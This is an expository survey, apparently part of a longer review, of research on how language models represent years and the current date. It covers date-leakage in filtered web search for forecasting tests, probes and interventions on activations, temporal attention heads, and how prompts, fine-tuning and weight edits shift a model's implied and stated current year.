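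### Date filters in search engines

Researchers who test forecasting often use a modern model and restrict its searches to pages from before a certain date, usually with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well these filters work. They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for pages from before each question opened. A language model then checked about 100 pages per question for later information.

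For 71% of the questions, at least one page found on Google contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. About a third of all pages contained something from after the date. These numbers are estimates because a model rated the pages, and its ratings exactly matched people's on only 76% of the 134 pages that people checked.

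The causes resemble those in the book collections. A database of missile tests dated from 2017, but its owners updated it until 2023. An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page gave its last update as 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be a war by 2024, because it listed none.

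El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. This improvement came from fewer than five leaky pages per question, on average.

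Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, found the same problem by examining the models' reasoning. They used 827 questions whose answers became known only after training ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. They split each explanation into claims and weighted each claim by its influence on the forecast. Without search, less than 1% of the weighted reasoning relied on later information. With date-filtered search, the share was between 16.7% and 18.5% for the three models. It fell to between 2.7% and 4.2% when a program checked the date of each claim and discarded those that came too late.

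## How years are stored inside language models

A language model can give the right years for two events and still put them in the wrong order, so its answers are a poor guide to what it has stored. Researchers therefore study its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In a transformer, each token has a vector of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds to them before the last layer turns the vector into a prediction.

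A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates a quantity, such as a year, from these vectors. Researchers train it on examples with known answers. If it then gives roughly the right years for new examples, the vectors must contain information about time, though the model may not use that information.

An *intervention* tests whether a model uses the information it stores. The researcher changes a vector or switches off part of the network, then checks whether the output changes. If changing a single number makes a model continue "In 1990 there" with "will" instead of "was", the model must use that number to choose the verb.

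### Reading dates from names and headlines

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Meta's Llama 2 models. To study time, they used 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Each input was just a name ("Cleopatra"), a title with its creator ("Stephen King's It") or a headline.

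They saved the vector of the last token at every layer and trained a separate probe for each layer. The predicted date is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, *w* · *h*, and training chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ (*y* − *w* · *h*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y* is the true date. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could memorise its training examples. The fit on new examples is

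*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *ŷ* is the predicted date and *ȳ* the average date. *R*² is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the probe does no better than always giving the average. At about 60% of the way through the network, the fits were:

| Model | Year of death | Release date | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
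| Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

If the headlines were spread evenly over the eleven years, guessing the middle date every time would give a typical (root-mean-square) error of 3.2 years. The probe on the largest model would reduce this error to 1.6 years.

The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting a question such as "What was the release date of" before a title made little difference, so the model seems to compute information about dates even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Adding ten random tokens before a name made the fit clearly worse. Probes with an extra layer of 256 units did little better than the weighted sum and sometimes worse, which suggests that dates lie roughly along a straight line in the space of vectors.

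### A timeline or a set of associations

The line could come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose a model has a separate marker for each century but does not represent their order. A probe could still fit well by learning from its training labels to output 1550 for one marker and 1650 for another.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training the probe without the historical figures from one century, then using it to date them. For each person, they measured error as the share of all figures whose predicted dates were closer to that person's true date than the person's own predicted date was. Random predictions would score 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, leaving out the century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised it from 0.105 to 0.122, and leaving out a year of headlines raised it from 0.182 to 0.200.

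A probe that relied on one marker per century should have done much worse. But the probe still had data from the centuries on either side, and people from the sixteenth century have a lot in common with people from the fifteenth and seventeenth. These overlapping associations could fill the gap even if the model had no timeline. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have a hierarchy of markers that doesn't follow century or decade boundaries.

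Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much ordinary word associations can explain. He used *static word vectors*, which summarise which words each word tends to appear near in a large collection of text. A word has the same vector in every context, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name. On the same historical figures, three sets of static vectors gave an *R*² between 0.42 and 0.57 for the year of death.

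Averaging has an obvious weakness, because the words in a name don't identify the person. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. They reflect the words around links to an article and the articles it has links with. For the 4,707 test figures with such a vector, the results were:

| Source of the vectors | *R*² | Median error (years) | Correlation within centuries |
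|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 |
| Vector of the person's Wikipedia article | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 |

The article vectors fit about as well as Llama 2. They had an advantage because the person was already identified, while Llama 2 had to identify the person from the name. Even so, a record of which words and people appear together is evidently enough for a good fit.

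The last column shows how well each method orders people who died in the same century. The values are low, but they would be low even if the models had a continuous timeline. Death years within a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years. Centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in the data, so the overall standard deviation must be about 29/√0.004, or 460 years, and Llama's *R*² implies a typical error of nearly 200 years. With errors that large, a probe that read a continuous timeline would reach a correlation of only about 0.13 within centuries. The low values therefore can't show whether Barenholtz is right that the models mostly sort people into centuries, which richer word associations could also do, and lack the finer order of a timeline.

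In a harder and more informative test, Barenholtz divided the figures into five equally large groups by year of death and dated each group with a probe trained on the other four. The article vectors had an *R*² of −0.27, worse than always guessing the average. Pythia reached 0.11 and Llama 0.19. These are poor fits, but the language models did better than the article vectors, which match or nearly match them on the ordinary test. Any information the language models contain beyond word associations supports only rough guesses about periods the probe wasn't trained on.

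In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit without training a probe. They used *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into one vector. They took the difference between the vectors of a few early texts and a few late ones as a direction, then ranked the remaining texts by how well their vectors lined up with it. With three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, one commercial model reached a Kendall's tau of 0.79, meaning it put two addresses in the right order about 90% of the time. An older model from OpenAI reached 0.59.

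Feuerstein and colleagues also tried world news from May 2020 to October 2025, averaging the vectors of each day's articles. The method ordered days between the early and late examples well but failed on days outside that range. They conclude that the direction reflects how the news changed over a certain period rather than time in general. For example, a direction that runs from lockdowns to the war in Gaza has no obvious continuation. The timestamp and the content time also nearly coincide in their data, so the method could be detecting either.

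### From a number to a distance from the present

A year is also a number, and a model might treat 1874 much as it treats 1,874 sheep. To see when the two come apart, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with three measures of distance. One was the number of digits that differ. Another was the numerical distance |log *i* − log *j*|, on which a fixed gap counts for less as the numbers get larger. The last starts from a reference year *R*:

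*d*(*i*, *j*) = | log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*| |

for two years on the same side of *R*. (If they are on opposite sides, the logarithms are added.) With *R* = 2025, the distance between 1900 and 2000 is log(125/25) = 1.6, while that between 1600 and 1700 is log(425/325) = 0.27. On the numerical measure, the two gaps are almost the same, at 0.05 and 0.06.

For most models, the distance based on 2025 matched the ratings best, but when the prompt said "number" instead of "year", the numerical distance usually matched best. The researchers then trained probes to read each distance from the activations of the ten open models during the task. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the numerical distance became readable in the early layers. The distance based on 2025 became readable in the middle layers and was clearest near the end, where the numerical distance faded. In the larger Llama 3 models, the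 distance based on 2025 became as readable as the numerical distance only in the last layers. The two smallest Llama models mainly encoded the numerical distance throughout.

This finding calls for some caution. Li and colleagues set the reference year to 2025 themselves because they thought fitting it to the data would mix up too many influences. When they estimated it from the ratings, they got 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for the largest Qwen model, but 2010 for the largest Llama model. The late layers also prepare the answer, so if a model's ratings follow the distance from the present, a probe on those layers may only be detecting the rating the model is about to give.

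The pattern may also come simply from the text that models are trained on. Three embedding models likewise placed years in the distant past and future close together. Texts contain much more information about how 1990 differs from 2010 than about how 2390 differs from 2410, so training on them would do little to separate the latter two.

### Does a straighter line of years help?

Models could find it easier to calculate with dates if they represent years along a line. But a model may fail before it starts calculating, because its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) has broken the date into awkward pieces. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared these two explanations in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They selected 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of dates from three existing datasets, and translated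 them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. With four date formats in each of the five languages, this made 15,000 questions.

They scored how badly each tokeniser splits a date. For example, Google's Gemma 3 splits "2034" into four digits and the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. They also trained probes to read years, months and days from the activations, and used *R*² as a measure of how straight the line is. Across models, the correlations were:

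| Language | Splitting of dates and accuracy in date arithmetic | Straightness and accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | weak | 0.75 |
| German | weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

In Hausa and Arabic, which have less training text, the models that failed were those that split dates badly. In English and Chinese, splitting hardly mattered, and models that stored years along straighter lines did better. A statistical model of all 285,000 answers from 19 language models showed the same pattern.

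The evidence is a little weaker than the large number of answers suggests, because straightness has only one value per model and language, or 95 in all. Bhatia and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational, and a better-trained model could have both a straighter line and better arithmetic without one causing the other. Some of the scores look odd too. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 19% in English while the 4-billion-parameter version got 55%, and OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have identical scores in all five languages. To show that the line affects arithmetic, someone would have to bend or straighten it in one model and see whether that model's arithmetic changed.

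### Switching off neurons and attention heads

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found one in Llama 2 7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19" and set the neuron's activity to various levels. This changed the predicted decade in all three of their examples.

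The neuron's main function may not be related to dates, though. The researchers also switched it off and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. Only two required the model to predict a digit of a year, and most of the others required the title of a song or album. For a second time neuron, none of the ten required a year. These neurons perhaps carry information about the popular culture of a period, which would help the model predict both dates and titles.

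Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, searched for the parts of a model that link a fact to its year. They concentrated on *attention heads*, the units in each layer that pass information from one token to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. For a prompt such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", the researchers estimated how much each connection in the network contributes:

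*S* = log P(answer | full model) − log P(answer | connection removed)

They kept the connections with a high *S* and discarded the rest, leaving a small network, or *circuit*, for each fact. They repeated this for sports teams, presidents, company heads and defence in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for undated facts such as the colour of a fruit's inside or the value of a Roman numeral. Two heads in Llama 2, one in layer 15 and one in layer 18, appeared in almost all the circuits for dated facts and in none for undated facts. Qwen1.5 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini each had one such head.

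Removing these *temporal heads* had the following effects. The first two columns give the average probability of the correct answer, and the third gives the F1 score on general quiz questions:

| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | Quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

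Without the heads, Llama 2 more often named a South Korean president from the wrong year, especially for years close to a change of president. The models lost between 12% and 27% of the probability they had given to the right answers, so most of their ability to use a year must depend on other parts. Removing the heads harmed recall of dated facts more than undated ones, but this was to be expected, because Park and colleagues had picked heads that mattered only for dated facts, apparently by testing the same kinds of facts.

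Two other results support the label "temporal". The heads still contributed, though less, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". The researchers also copied a head's output from a prompt that the model answered correctly and added it to one where the model had got the year wrong. In one case, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for that year. Of the heads they tried, the one in layer 18 corrected the most answers.

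### The current year that verb tense implies

A language model has no clock, but the verb tense it uses for a given year can show which year it treats as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They prompted models with "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probability of the past tense ("was" and "were") with that of the present and future ("is", "are" and "will"). The *implied current year* is the first year for which the past tense is less probable than the present and future combined. For example, if a model gives the past tense 70% for 2021, 55% for 2022 and 40% for 2023, and the other forms the remainder, its implied current year is 2023.

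These five words made up over 90% of the probability on average in each of 13 base models (models that have not been fine-tuned). Other sentences gave similar results, including some that put the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2021".

The implied year was close to the training cutoff. For comparison, the researchers used a 2024 method from Cheng and colleagues that identifies which monthly version of Wikipedia articles a model predicts best, as measured by perplexity.

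| Model | Training cutoff | Implied year | Least surprising Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (three sizes), GPT-NeoX, GPT-J | September 2020 | 2019 or 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | early 2023 | 2022 | early 2020 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | early 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
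| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | 2022 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

The implied year was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, for which this version gave January 2029. Without that model, the average error would be under five months.

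The perplexity method was only six months off for the five models from 2020, and all its large errors were on newer models. It finds the version of Wikipedia that a model has learned best, which can be years older than the newest text in the training data. The two methods therefore measure somewhat different things.

An average error of 0.85 years is only modest evidence for the method, because the 13 models have cutoffs in only two years, and always answering 2023 would give an average error of 1.15 years. Better evidence is that the method separates the two groups completely, giving 2019 or 2020 for the older models and 2021 or later for the newer ones. A test on models with a wider range of cutoffs, including vintage models such as talkie, would be more convincing.

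When the implied year is wrong, it is nearly always too early, probably because models have seen relatively little text about the period just before their cutoff. A model trained up to December 2023, for example, has seen relatively little text about 2023. This probably also explains why the vintage models' surprisal starts to rise shortly before their cutoff.

Facts about recent events are a much worse guide to the cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 about the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and 81% of their answers were correct for an earlier instance. The models' choice of tense also failed to show what they treated as the present when the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and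 Cortina, there", the models preferred the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, after the cutoff.

### Where the implied and the stated year come from

The researchers also asked OLMo 2 directly what year it is, using ten versions of the question, and averaged the answers to get the *stated current year*. They chose OLMo 2 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and earlier versions of the model from different points in training.

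Pretraining had two stages with different collections of text. The researchers counted how often "In [year] there" preceded each tense in samples of both, and found the year at which the past tense stopped being more common. That year was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The implied year also rose, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The models apparently learned the implied year from the grammar of their training text, and that year changed little after that.

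The smaller model gave a consistent year only after fine-tuning. After pretraining, its ten answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example questions and answers, it always output 2023, the most common year in those examples. To test whether the examples caused this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered versions. The model's answer became 2021 when they removed every example that contained a year, and 2223 when they instead added 200 to every year.

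A finished chatbot can therefore state the same year that its grammar implies without having stored one current year that it uses for both. In OLMo 2, the two years match because the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples happen to end around the same time.

### One direction for past and future

To find out how a year determines the tense, van Adrichem and colleagues swapped parts of the activations between prompts. They took two prompts with different years, such as "In 1990, there" and "In 2050, there", and looked for a single direction *v* in the space of vectors that carries the difference. The swap changes the vector *h* of the first prompt to

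*h*′ = *h* + [(*h*ₛ − *h*) · *v*] *v*

where *h*ₛ is the vector of the second prompt and *v* has length 1. If *h* has a value of −3 along the direction and *h*ₛ has +5, the swap moves *h* by 8 along that direction and leaves everything else as it was. Training adjusts *v* until the swap makes the first prompt produce the tense that belongs to the second. A direction that works on new pairs is a *one-dimensional subspace*, which means that a single number is enough to carry the information.

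The researchers trained on 20,480 pairs of years between 1000 and 4000 in OLMo 2 7B and found such a direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. A random direction succeeded in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs where both years already had the same tense. The method also failed completely on a network with random weights, so it can't create a working direction where the model has learned nothing.

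Further tests suggest that the direction holds the size of any four-digit number in the early layers and becomes more specific to years in later ones. Taking *h*ₛ from a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" worked at least 90% of the time in several early layers, but only 35% of the time by layer 22. Taking it from a phrase without a year, such as "In summary there", mostly had no effect, although it worked up to 46% of the time in a few layers. The shift from general numbers to years agrees with the order that Li and colleagues found with probes, and the intervention also shows that the model uses the information.

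But the test only distinguishes the past tense from the other tenses, so a direction that separated past years from the rest would pass it as easily as one that put all years in order. The result explains how the model chooses between "was" and "will", but it doesn't show whether the same direction also places 1850 before 1900.

The researchers switched off a few layers at a time at one token and watched how the answer changed. For the implied year, the largest effects came from early layers at the tokens of the year and from later layers at the end of the prompt. They found no comparable pattern for the stated year. The important places differed between "Current year:" and "What is the current year?", and the first token often mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time. Switching off whole layers is crude, so it could have missed a smaller part that the two years share.

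### Changing the current year

Developers often put the date in a chatbot's *system prompt*, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's messages. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested every year from 1900 to 2250, using a version of OLMo 2 1B that they had fine-tuned with such a prompt. The model's stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its implied year matched in only six (1.7%). The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only when the prompt gave a year in that range. Without the special fine-tuning, the stated year matched about half the time, and the implied year moved just as little.

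They also tried fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, and *weight editing*, which makes a small targeted change to the network's parameters. For eight target years, the stated and the implied year were:

| Target | Prompt | Shifted examples | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
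| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The two edits are the clearest evidence that the two years are separate. Each edit changed the year it targeted to within six years of the intended value and left the other year unchanged.

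Fine-tuning on shifted examples appeared to move the implied year of three models forward to 2029, 2040 and 2050, but it had muddled their use of tense instead of really changing the year they treated as the present. The models were scored by the average of −log P(right tense) over all years from 1900 to 2250, with the target year taken as the present. They scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, which is worse than the 0.69 that results from giving both tenses a probability of 50%. The past tense was correctly the more probable one for all years before the switch in tense, so the models must often have given it the higher probability for later years too, as in "In 2200 there was". The edits aimed at the implied year scored 0.10 or less.

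The figures of 94.6% and 1.7% come from one small model, and others behave differently. With the year in the system prompt, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters all stated it correctly every time. The implied year matched the prompt in about 1% of cases for the two smaller models and 53% for the largest. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the implied year matched more often than the stated year (40% against 23%). Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the implied year matched in only 26% of cases for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Prompting can therefore change the implied year in some models, but it didn't do so reliably in any of those tested.

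A modern model told to act as if it were 1995, for example to test forecasts on past events, will probably give 1995 if asked for the date, but it may still write about 2010 in the past tense. Asking for the date is therefore a poor check on whether the instruction has worked. A model can also make the opposite error and treat a date before its training cutoff as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention a report that Google's Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented training cutoff was June 2025.
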